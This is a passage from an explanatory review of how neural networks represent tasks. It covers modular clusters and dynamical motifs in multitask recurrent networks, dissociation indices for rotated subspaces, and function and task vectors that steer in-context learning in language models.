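Whether clusters appeared depended heavily on the units' nonlinear activation function. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80% of those with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that replaces negative values with zero, formed only two, the minimum that the clustering method allowed. When networks learned tasks one after another, with a technique that protects earlier learning, their units became less specialized for particular tasks and resembled recorded prefrontal neurons more closely. Brains also learn many tasks in sequence, so the neat clusters from training on interleaved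 tasks are weak evidence about why brains have areas.

Task-selective parts also occur in networks that aren't recurrent. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports them in simple feedforward networks and in a small transformer that learned five rules for calculating with binary sequences. In the feedforward networks, the subnetwork extracted for a rule kept more of its accuracy on that rule than on the others, although performance on the others varied with how much computation the rules shared. Han and colleagues report a related pattern of neuron overlap in large language models.

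### Dynamical motifs

Yang's lesions did not explain what a cluster does or why damaging it affects some tasks and not others. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained similar networks on 15 tasks and analysed how their activity changes over time. Exactly one rule unit is on throughout a trial, so the rule adds the same values to the units' weighted sums at every moment, like an extra bias that differs from task to task.

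The inputs stay constant during each period of a trial, apart from noise, so Driscoll and colleagues could look for fixed points in each period. These are states in which the activity stops changing. Activity moves towards a stable fixed point from every side and away from an unstable one in at least one direction. An unstable point can act as a decision boundary, since activity on either side of it ends up in different places. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because activity stays wherever it settles on the ring. The researchers use the term dynamical motif for a recurring arrangement of fixed points that carries out one computation.

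In the MemoryPro and MemoryAnti tasks, the network receives a direction, has to remember it after it disappears, and responds when the fixation signal ends. The correct response is in the same direction in MemoryPro and in the opposite direction in MemoryAnti. In a network trained on both, the rule input moved the activity to a different starting point for each task. When the stimulus appeared, the activity moved towards a different stable fixed point in each task. From then on, both tasks used the same ring of activity states, and the position on the ring corresponded to the response direction. The network therefore needed different computations for the two tasks only while the stimulus was present, and could use the same ones for memory and response.

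A ring that stores the response must also keep it from reaching the output too early. In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the ring lay in directions of activity that the output weights cancelled out. When the fixation signal ended, the ring rotated into directions that affected the output. Brain regions could similarly use a communication subspace to withhold information from one another.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks share a motif by changing one rule input into the other in 20 equal steps and tracking the relevant fixed point. They counted the motif as shared if the point moved smoothly and kept its stability. By this test, two categorization tasks shared a decision boundary. For a delayed Anti task and an immediate Pro task, the relevant point jumped and changed its stability. The test is better at establishing sharing than at ruling it out, because another path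 between the two rule inputs might have connected the points smoothly.

Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs. This suggests that the sharing isn't simply a result of having too few units to build separate motifs.

### Gating without separate units

A rule can gate a stimulus by shifting the activity that the stimulus acts on, as an example with one unit shows. Suppose the unit's activity x changes at the rate x − x³, so that it moves away from 0 and settles at 1 or −1. The rule has brought x to −0.3 in one task and to −0.9 in another when a brief stimulus adds 0.5. In the first task, x jumps past 0 to 0.2 and continues to 1. In the second, x reaches only −0.4 and falls back to −1, so the stimulus has no lasting effect. Both tasks use the same unit, however, so removing it would ruin both.

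The trained networks do this with many units. Fixed points for other tasks often remain, but they don't interfere because the activity stays closer to those used for the current task. The rule can therefore put the same units in a different state, as the context signal did in the network that Mante and colleagues trained to judge motion or colour. It doesn't have to switch one set of units off and another on.

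Driscoll and colleagues also tested directly how much the rule input can control. They trained a network on every task except MemoryAnti and then froze all its weights. Next they trained only a new rule input for MemoryAnti, which in a network of 256 units means adjusting 256 numbers and leaving all 65,536 recurrent weights alone. The network learned the task. Pre-training on just two tasks, one with an Anti response and one with a memory period, worked about as well as pre-training on all 14. Networks that had never practised an Anti task learned MemoryAnti much more slowly or failed. This is strong evidence for the control claim, because the task signal was the only thing that training could change. The method also worked less well for two matching tasks whose computations no other task used, which is what one would expect if the rule mostly selects among existing motifs. (A third task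 with an unusual motif, an immediate Anti response, was easy to learn anyway.)

In networks whose units could only be positive, however, different motifs relied on different clusters of units. Removing the cluster for delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. The removal hardly changed the fixed points while the stimulus was present, but it kept the ring from rotating properly towards the output afterwards. The boundaries between clusters were somewhat arbitrary, and for two of the six example lesions the researchers combined neighbouring clusters. Still, the lesions support a version of the separate-parts claim in which different computations use different units and tasks that need the same computation share them.

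Designers can also build a gate into the network. *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts, 2026) compared plain feedforward networks with networks that process the task cue in a separate stream and use it to select information about the stimulus. Some of the networks with a cue stream multiplied the stimulus signals by gates, and others joined the two kinds of information. When networks trained on six of nine possible tasks were tested on three new combinations of familiar parts, a plain network got 49% of trials right, and the networks with a cue stream got between 66% and 95%. After training on only three tasks, both kinds scored about 25%. The separate cue stream thus helped only when training covered enough combinations to show which parts the tasks had in common.

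### Modules that are not made of units

Tanh networks learn the tasks but form few clusters of units, which makes them the difficult case for the claim that networks divide into separate parts. Driscoll and colleagues found that the similarities between task periods in these networks resembled those in networks with clusters. They concluded that tanh networks have clusters too, but along directions of activity that don't line up with single units.

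Two units can show what this means. Let signal a carry the information for task A and signal b the information for task B, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

- unit 1 = (a − b) / √2
- unit 2 = (a + b) / √2

The network recovers a by adding the two units and b by subtracting unit 1 from unit 2, dividing the result by √2 in each case. If a is 1 and b is 0 during task A, both units are at 0.71. If a is 0 and b is 1 during task B, unit 1 is at −0.71 and unit 2 is at 0.71. Each unit is equally active in both tasks, so its FTV is 0.

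| What is removed | Output in task A | Output in task B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The direction in which both units rise together | 0 | 1 |
| The direction in which one rises as the other falls | 1 | 0 |

Removing either unit halves the output in both tasks, so a researcher who lesions units would conclude that the tasks share everything. Removing a direction instead, by subtracting only the part of the activity that lies along it, gives a perfect double dissociation.

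The example also suggests why the activation function matters. Task B needs unit 1 to be negative, which tanh allows and softplus doesn't. A softplus network could add a constant to keep both units positive, but this would raise their activity, and Driscoll and colleagues penalized high activity in training. They argue that the positivity constraint and the activity penalty together push motifs onto separate units. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most of Yang's networks with the positive-only version of tanh formed just two clusters.

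### Three levels and a dissociation index

Saha and colleagues turned the idea of rotated modules into a test. They multiply a network's activity h by a matrix Q and divide the result into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. They define three levels of modularity by what Q may do:

- At the unit level, Q can only reorder the units, so each part is a set of whole units.
- At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the activity, as in the example above.
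- At the linear level, Q can also stretch and skew the activity within a limit, provided that one can undo the change.

The linear level matters when two signals are not at right angles. If signal a moves only unit 1 and signal b moves units 1 and 2 equally, their directions are 45 degrees apart. No rotation can put them on separate axes, but each signal can have its own axis if the axes are skewed.

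Each level includes the one before it. To compare them, the researchers remove one part at every time step, run the network and measure the loss of accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation index (DDI) is

DDI = max( min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0 )

where S₁ and S₂ are the losses on the two tasks when each loses its own part, and C₁ and C₂ are the collateral losses when it loses the other task's part. The index is therefore positive only if the smaller intended loss exceeds the larger collateral one.

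They applied it to networks that they had trained on 11 of Yang's tasks, using Anti and DM1 as a pair with no computation in common:

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

By the FTV measure, 74% of units in the softplus network were specialized for one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Removing the tanh network's most specialized units impaired performance on the other task too much to count as a dissociation. Searching for a better assignment of the tanh network's units raised the index only to 0.08.

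The tanh network has considerable separation that lesioning units does not reveal. But it is probably not just a rotated softplus network, since a rotation would then have brought its index to about 0.7. Either its computations overlap more than the softplus network's, or the search failed to find the best directions.

When two tasks shared their core computation, the index stayed close to zero. For DM1 and its delayed version, the best linear result was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks, and the figures were similar for DM1 and a version in which the network must also ignore the second channel. This fits the motif account well, because a delayed decision needs everything that an ordinary decision needs. Damage to the memory could therefore impair the delayed task alone, but damage to the decision would impair both tasks.

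Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on a version of the motion-or-colour task from Mante's experiment. Analysis at the level of units or rotations found almost no dissociation, and only the linear level worked. The intact networks averaged 87.2% correct on both judgments. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered it to 84.6% on motion and 55.8% on colour. The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the collateral losses are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The dissociation is stronger than it looks, because guessing gives 50% correct and even a perfect dissociation would normally score only about 0.37.

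In the same networks, a direction that predicts a variable well may not be one the network needs for the task. Regression, which Mante and colleagues used on their recordings, found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion well and another that predicted the colour well. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A third direction predicted the context almost perfectly, and the network could still do the task without it. The networks may still have used the context, because the context signal arrived as an input at every time step and could shift the units' operating points before the researchers removed anything from their activity.

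### Could the search create the separation?

A network with 256 units has so many possible directions that a computer search may find two sets that separate two tasks even when the network doesn't use those sets separately. This is most concerning at the linear level, where the search can stretch and skew the activity as well as rotate it.

The main reply is that the search required each subspace to contain enough information for a simple readout to produce the right answers for its task, while the test involved running the whole network without that subspace on 500 new trials per task. A subspace that merely contained useful information could pass the search and fail the test, as happened with the directions from regression. The search also fails when expected, as it did for tasks that share a computation. In the motion-or-colour networks, random transformations with the same amount of stretching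 gave an average index of 0.0009. Shuffling the correct answers before the search gave an index of 0.010, compared with 0.26 for the unshuffled answers.

These results make it unlikely that flexibility alone produces the dissociations, but the exact values are less reliable. Testing on new trials guards against directions that fit the accidents of particular trials, but not against choosing the most favourable result afterwards, and the researchers did some of this. During the search, they kept whichever version did best on a rough estimate of how selective the ablation would be. The linear figures of 0.70 and 0.47 are also the highest across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried. The controls with random transformations and shuffled answers come from the motion-or-colour networks, so they don't directly test the figure of 0.47.

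The separated subspaces also do not account for the whole computation. Removing everything outside them from the motion-or-colour networks lowered accuracy to about 72% on both judgments. These networks are therefore more like the earlier example of a shared unit with a helper than the switched pair, except that each task has its own helper.

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues used the same three levels to look for separate subspaces in trained vision and language models. For vision, they rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles and looked for one subspace for content and another for style. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's 99 nearest neighbours in the linear style subspace shared its style 16.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. The equivalent ratio for content was 5.3. Rotations gave ratios of 7.2 and 2.6, and sets of units gave ratios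 barely above 1, the value that would mean no separation. The three levels ranked in the same order in most of the other model families, but in ResNets, an older design, the separation was weak at every level.

The researchers tried to separate grammar from meaning in three language models, the largest of which was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. Given a sentence, the meaning subspace should pick out a paraphrase from among sentences with the same grammatical structure, and the grammar subspace should pick out a sentence with the same structure from among paraphrases. They scored each subspace by how much better it was than the other at its own task, where 0 means no better and 1 means that the other always failed. In GPT-2 XL, the linear subspaces scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning, while sets of units scored 0 on both.

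This is weaker evidence of modularity than the results from recurrent networks, because the researchers didn't remove the subspaces and test what the models could still do. The scores show that grammar and meaning can be read from different directions. The regression directions in the motion-or-colour networks were just as readable, but those networks worked without them.

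## Task vectors in language models

Yang's and Driscoll's recurrent networks received a separate input that identified the task, but a language model has to infer the task from its prompt, which sometimes contains only examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a capable model continues with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task without any change to its weights. In 2023, two groups independently found that the model forms a compact representation of the task as it does so. Copying this representation into the model while it processes another prompt makes it perform the task there.

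### Extracting a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues first ran a crude test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They took prompts that each showed several pairs of opposites and averaged the residual stream at the last token over these prompts. They then added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word without examples. GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The average apparently contained information about the task, mixed with much other information about the prompts.

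To isolate the task, the researchers looked at individual attention heads. Their method has five steps:

1. For each task t and each head, average the head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. Call this average ā(t).
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small" and the examples no longer show a rule. Run the model on this corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with ā(t), and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
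3. Average the rise over all tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest effect. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters.
4. Add up the average outputs ā(t) of these heads. The sum is the function vector for task t.
5. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

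The ranking in step 3 averages over tasks, so the same heads supply the vector for every task and only their outputs differ. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

The researchers tested the vectors on six tasks: giving opposites, capitalizing words, naming capital cities, translating from English to French, and forming past tenses and plurals. The average accuracies were:

| Model | What the researchers added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
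|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Average residual stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Nothing | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The test included only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores, not how well the model does the task overall. On 34 further tasks, the vectors brought GPT-J to 46.1% and Llama 2 to 74.2% when the models were given no examples.

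The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence such as "The word 'x' means", the vector for opposites raised the share of continuations that contained the opposite of x from 1.5% to 55.2%. With the translation vector, the model completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

### Why the later layers must do the work

Some function vectors work partly by making certain words more likely, but this is usually not enough to account for their accuracy. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for capital cities directly into scores for words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built new vectors that favoured the same 100 words to the same degree as the originals. The new vectors reached 58.1% accuracy on capital cities, compared with 83.2% for the original, and only 4.8% on opposites, compared with 48.2%.

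The vector for opposites also cannot work by simple arithmetic on word meanings. If adding a vector v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would lead back to "hot", so v would have to be zero. The computation that produces opposites must therefore change different words in different ways.

Adding the vector at early-middle layers had a strong effect, but the effect fell sharply at late layers. If the vector directly raised the answer's score, it should also work when added just before the output. Instead, it needs several more layers of computation after it, so Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a task rather than performing it.

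Some function vectors also combine. Suppose the input is a list of countries and the task is to name the capital of the last one. The researchers built a vector for it from three others:

last capital = last item + capital of first item − first item

With this vector and no examples, GPT-J answered 60% of questions correctly, compared with 15% using the vector extracted from examples of the task itself and 32% when given ten examples instead. This resembles the way Tafazoli's monkeys combined a familiar judgment with a familiar response. However, the same method reached only 7% for giving the opposite of the last word, compared with 25% with ten examples, and 6% for translating the last word into French, compared with 45% with ten examples.

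### The same idea from the residual stream

Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson reported a parallel finding in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), which appeared online on the same day as the preprint by Todd and colleagues but used different models and tasks. They took their task vectors directly from the residual stream, without searching for important attention heads (*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, 2026).

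A task vector can be taken from a prompt that lists pairs such as "big -> small" and ends with a new word and an arrow. It is the state of the residual stream at that last arrow, in a chosen layer. When the model later processes "hot ->" without examples, the researcher replaces the state at the arrow with the saved one. This removes anything the model had already gathered there about "hot", so if the model still answers "cold", later layers must have read the word from its own position and combined it with the task vector.

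Both methods paste activity into a prompt that lacks it, which shows that the activity is sufficient to make the model perform the task. There is also evidence that it is necessary, as *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) notes that in-context learning collapses when researchers erase the activity of the function-vector heads. The paper also finds that a vector from several examples is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per example. The weights come from the heads' attention, which is stronger for examples that leave less doubt about the task. For instance, "big -> small" is a clear example of opposites, so it would get more weight than a pair that also fits another rule.

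*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that, in three small Pythia models, some candidate function-vector heads support the correct answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but the same heads could support correct answers in another task. Different sets of heads can also produce equally good task vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects the heads whose output on a task's prompts differs most from their average output on ordinary text. For one task, only two of the ten heads selected this way were among the ten with the largest causal effect, but the best vector from each set scored the same.

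### Instructions and examples

People usually prompt a language model with instructions rather than examples. If the model has a single representation of "name the capital", an instruction and a list of examples should both produce it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extracted function vectors from short written instructions for about 50 tasks. For the corrupted prompts, they used text such as unrelated passages or instructions for other tasks.

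The instruction vectors worked, raising accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But most of the important heads differed between the two kinds of prompt. Of the top 20 for each, only 7 were shared in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and only 4 in those with 8 billion. Chance would give less than one shared head in either size, so the two mechanisms do overlap.

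Adding the instruction and example vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone. This is only weak evidence that they carry different information, because adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models. Davidson and colleagues made a more informative comparison by choosing heads with one kind of prompt and building the vector from those heads' outputs on the other kind. Heads chosen with instructions mostly remained useful when their outputs came from examples. The reverse combination, with heads chosen using examples and outputs taken from instructions, lost more accuracy. Instructions therefore seem to rely partly on heads that play a minor role when the model learns from examples.

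### The format of the question

The vector also depends on the format of the examples. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors still worked when the labels and punctuation around the examples changed, with an average accuracy of 40.0% across 20 layouts when the new prompt had no examples. All of these layouts asked for an open-ended answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied the format more widely. They tested four models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters on seven relations, such as opposites and cause and effect, presented as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language and multiple-choice questions.

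Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Vectors from the same type of question were much more alike, even across relations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the larger Llama model (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

The measurements show that format dominates the vector, but the model could still have a common representation of "opposite". Suppose that each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, with all the different parts at right angles. Each vector then has length √10. Two relations in the same format share only the format part, so their cosine similarity is 9/10. The same relation in two formats shares only the relation part, so the similarity is 1/10, even though both vectors contain the same representation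 of the relation.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose output was similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever their format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In every model, none of the top five heads for concept vectors were among the top five for function vectors.

To compare their effects, the researchers gave the model a prompt with three pairs of opposites followed by two English–French translations, and then a new word. For "salty", the larger Llama model's favourite continuation was the beginning of the French word "salé". The table gives the largest changes in probability, in percentage points, after they added a vector for opposites:

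| Where the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French function vector pushed the model towards the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for the opposite of salty, so it encoded both the relation and the language. The multiple-choice vector mostly made the model start a multiple-choice-style answer.

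Concept vectors are cleaner, but they could barely start a task in a prompt without examples. They worked only when the prompt already contained the relation and something else was competing with it. A more abstract representation can thus have less control over what the model does. Saha's motion-or-colour networks were a more extreme case, since removing directions that predicted a variable well made almost no difference. The two kinds of heads might work in sequence, with one identifying the relation and the other applying it, or the concept heads might be a backup. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

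### Tasks that need several vectors

Most of this research uses tasks with one-word answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) assembled a more varied set of 3,096 tasks and used it to test task vectors in Llama-3-8B, with another language model grading the answers. A single vector worked well for only a small subset of the tasks. Task vectors did well at turning sentences into commands and sorting topics into given categories, but failed at labelling each word in a sentence with its part of speech, which the model could do when it saw examples.

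To find out why, the researchers used a task with several parts, in which the model read a description of a car and wrote its colour, city and model name in JSON. While the model wrote its answer without examples, they replaced the state at the current token with states from different points in the answer to an earlier example.

The state from just before the colour in the earlier answer made the model write the new car's colour, not the old one's, so it carried something like "now give the colour". States from other points did the same for the city and the field names. The usual single vector taken at the arrow before the answer changed the average probability of the right next token by at most 0.01. The vectors for the separate steps raised it to between 0.42 and 0.93, depending on the token.

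These results come from one model and one kind of structured answer. They suggest that the task representation changes as the model writes, reflecting the current step more than the whole assignment. The activity of Driscoll's recurrent networks likewise moved from one motif to the next during a trial.

### How far into the network the task appears

It is natural to describe a task representation that guides later computation as "early". Measurements of depth make the word look misleading:

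| Measurement | Model | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues insert a function vector | GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 32% |
| Todd and colleagues insert a function vector | Llama 2 (70B) | 26 of 80 | 33% |
| Tikhonov and colleagues find the best layer for replacement | Llama-3-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% |

Todd and colleagues used a fixed depth for these tests, about a third of the way through the model, so their two rows show a depth where insertion works, but not necessarily the best one. Insertion must also leave enough layers for the model to carry out the task. To find where the model represents the task most clearly, researchers have to examine its activity without any insertion.

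Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, did this first in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one of them, each task was a different loaded die. The model saw a sequence of rolls and had to predict the next one without knowing which die had produced them. With three dice, the residual stream in the middle layers was close to

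h = m + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + u

where m is the average state at that position, u depends only on the latest roll, and θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the task vectors of the three dice. The weights β are never negative and add up to 1. They closely followed the probability of each die given the rolls so far.

Suppose there are only two dice, equally likely at the start. Die A shows a six half the time and die B one time in ten. After one six, the probability of A is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. After a second six, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96. The state starts halfway between the two task vectors and moves towards A's as the evidence builds up. When Yan and colleagues set the weights on the task vectors to values they chose, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture, so the weights control the output.

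Models trained on many dice could also predict the rolls of unfamiliar ones. They did this using a different subspace, nearly orthogonal to the task vectors, which tracked statistics of the sequence such as how often each number had come up. Suppressing the task subspace removed 211% of the benefit of context on the main training dice but only 12% on new dice. (The loss can exceed 100% because the researchers subtracted more than the whole component.) Suppressing the other subspace removed 4% on the main dice and 96% on new ones. These results show a double dissociation between two ways of identifying the task, but they don't show that different dice use different parts of the model.

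Yan and colleagues then examined 12 pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters on 12 of the word tasks from Todd and colleagues. After one example, the state's position relative to the task vectors identified the right task out of five about as often as chance. After four examples, it did so at least 97% of the time. The share of activity in the task subspace rose through the early layers, peaked between 41% and 71% of the way through the model, and then declined. All the models except Gemma-3-4B clearly separated these tasks from unusual variants, such as writing the answer backwards. This evidence is observational, since the researchers intervened only in the small models.

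They tentatively explain the rise and fall in terms of three stages. Early layers compute statistics that are useful for many tasks. In the small model that learned linear regression, for example, suppressing the directions in the first five layers that mattered for new tasks also hurt performance on familiar ones. By the middle layers, the model has enough information to place its state in the task subspace. The last layers convert this information into a prediction of the next token, and the task is no longer a separate component that one can simply add or subtract.

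In one experiment, an instruction-tuned Llama model received a prompt with a series of yes-or-no answers typical of a psychopath, followed by a new statement to accept or reject. At layer 12, the model's states for different statements converged on a representation of the same persona. At the last layer, they split by whether the model was about to answer yes or no.

"Early" is therefore accurate only if it means "before the answer forms". The exact depth also depends on how hard the task is to recognize. In another version of the persona experiment, where the prompt listed statements in character, the persona was already visible in the first few layers. When the small models had to track longer patterns, the task representation was clearest one layer deeper.

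A transformer can learn in context without forming a task representation. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from random processes in which each state depends on the one before. They traced the circuits by cutting one connection at a time. When training included few processes, the model learned to recognize them. Its first attention layer linked each state to the previous one, and its second pooled information from the whole sequence into a representation of the process. This representation changed how later parts of the network responded to the current state. When training included enough different processes, the model instead looked up what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which does not require identifying the process first.

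### What insertion cannot show

Inserting a task vector is like setting the context signal c in the small networks described earlier. The output of those networks alone could not show whether the two contexts used separate units, and language models have the same ambiguity. The vectors for opposites and translation might activate different heads and neurons in later layers, or they might put the same ones into different states. The same heads write both vectors, but this is little evidence either way because those heads come before the parts in question. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from a list and transforming it may rely on different mechanisms, since vectors for the two sometimes combine well. They did not damage either mechanism to see whether the other still worked. Finding out which parts respond requires changing the task vector while keeping the rest of the prompt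 the same, then measuring what the later heads do.

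## Changing the task inside a model while the prompt stays fixed

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, developed request-patching, an early way to change the task inside a model while the data stay the same. They gave a model one story with a question about its city and another story with a different question. When they copied the middle-layer residual stream at the last token from the first prompt into the second, the model named the second story's city. In 98 of the 106 model-task combinations they tested, the right answer kept more than 70% of its normal probability.

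Request-patching shows that the copied activity controls what the later layers retrieve, but not how individual parts of those layers respond. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) also measured those individual responses, so their experiment is the most direct test of the control claim in language models so far.

### Three facts and two questions

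Each prompt states whether the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C are present or absent, where A, B and C stand for made-up names such as Pibepaka and Kupepezi. In the "compose path" task, the model has to answer whether A→B and B→C are both present. In the "read direct edge" task, it has to answer whether A→C is present. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the question. For example, if A→B and B→C are present and A→C is absent, the right answer is yes in the first task and no in the second. The tasks require opposite answers for four of the eight possible combinations of arrows.

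The researchers used five open models: Google's Gemma-2-9B, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and two sizes of Falcon-H1 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters). The models answered 89% to 100% of the test prompts correctly.

One experiment changed a fact inside Gemma and Qwen by editing the activity over the tokens that stated it, with the same edit under both questions. When the fact was relevant to the question, the edit moved the answer 13 to 17 logits further in Gemma and 36 to 52 further in Qwen, depending on the fact. This difference has the same form as the interaction formula for gating, but any model that does both tasks correctly must show such an interaction in its answers. A more informative test, of where the interaction arises, kept the edited fact in place but restored the original activity at the last tokens of the prompt, after the question. This removed about 97% of the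 difference in Qwen and about half in Gemma. The researchers restored the activity at layer 32 of 40 in Qwen but at layer 23 of 42 in Gemma, so Gemma's later layers may still have moved the fact to the last tokens.

### Influence and importance

Mohapatra and Bassett then selected three attention heads in each model, labeled H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one point in the residual stream after them. They measured all four sites at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

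Influence is how far a later site moves when one nudges an earlier head. Each site has a fixed task direction, which is the difference between its average activity under the two questions, minus the part that separates true answers from false ones. The researchers pushed a head's output two standard deviations forwards along its task direction, and in a separate run two standard deviations backwards. The influence of the head on a later site is

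I = (z⁺ − z⁻) / 4

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the later site's positions along its own task direction after the two pushes, also in standard deviations. Everything in between reacts normally, so the measure includes effects that travel through other components.

Importance is how much the answer suffers when one replaces a site's activity with its average:

P = m − m_replaced

where the margin m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. A head can be equally important in two tasks and still influence different later sites.

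The influence values changed with the question. In the smaller Falcon model, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.011 when the model composed a path to 0.024 when it read a direct edge, while H1's influence on the residual stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035. These effects are small. Even for the largest, a push of one standard deviation moved the later site by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation.

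To compare whole patterns, the researchers treated the six influence values (one for each pair of an earlier and a later site) as a vector and measured the angle between the vectors for the two tasks. They did the same with the four importance values. The angle is 0° if all the values grow or shrink by the same factor. In four models, the influence pattern rotated more than the importance pattern, but the extra rotation in Falcon-H1-7B was under one degree:

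| Model | Influence angle minus importance angle, all sites | Influence angle, heads only | Importance angle, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.17° | 0.48° | 1.17° |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.98° | 30.91° | 9.42° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.22° | 13.48° | 4.89° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.83° | 8.50° | 12.65° |

The first column is weak evidence that influence depends on the task more than importance does. Replacing the residual stream removes far more information than replacing one head, so this one site accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of every importance vector, and the vector can hardly rotate. In Gemma, the importance of the residual stream fell from 8.04 logits in the path task to 3.31 in the edge task, yet the importance vector rotated by only 4.15°. When the residual stream is excluded, importance rotated more than influence in two of the four models, and none of the differences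 was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Gemma's influence pattern turned by about 34° with all sites included, but by less than 1° among the three heads alone. H2 affected H3 more strongly in the edge task. Presumably this one influence dominates the heads-only vector, so increasing it would lengthen the vector without turning it much. The influences therefore change with the task, but the angles are a poor measure of how much.

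### Rewriting the task at layer 12

A different question in the prompt could affect the model in many ways, so Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the task inside Gemma and Qwen. They used two simpler tasks. In one, the model had to answer whether the arrow in fact 1 was present, and in the other, whether the arrow in fact 2 was present. The two questions differed only in the digit.

They computed the average difference in activity between the two questions just before layer 12, about 30% of the way through either model, and added it at every position from the digit to the end of the prompt. They subtracted it to switch the task in the other direction. This is the kind of task vector Todd and colleagues inserted at a similar depth, except that it covers several token positions. In every prompt used to compute it, facts 1 and 2 were both present or both absent, so the right answer was the same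 under both questions and the difference could not simply encode a different answer.

After the edit, both models gave the answer for the fact that the edit selected on all 512 prompts where the two facts differed, even though the written question still contained the other digit. The average margin for the answer to the written question fell from +8.99 to −8.97 logits in Gemma and from +24.10 to −24.13 in Qwen. On 512 prompts where the two facts agreed, both models kept the correct answer. Random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers in either model.

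The random edits rule out the possibility that any sufficiently large disturbance would have the same effect. This test is easy to pass, because a random direction among thousands will rarely match one that the model uses for anything. The prompts where the facts agreed are a better control, because an edit that just reversed the model's answers would have failed on all of them.

The perfect score is less surprising than it may seem, because the two prompts are identical up to the digit. If the researchers had replaced the activity at every position from the digit on with the exact activity from the other prompt, the model would have computed the same thing from layer 12 on as it does for the other question, and its answer would have switched. They found that an average from prompts with other names works just as well, whatever the facts are. At this depth, the difference between "read fact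 1" and "read fact 2" must therefore be close to a fixed addition that doesn't depend on the content of the facts. This is good evidence for both the representation claim and the control claim.

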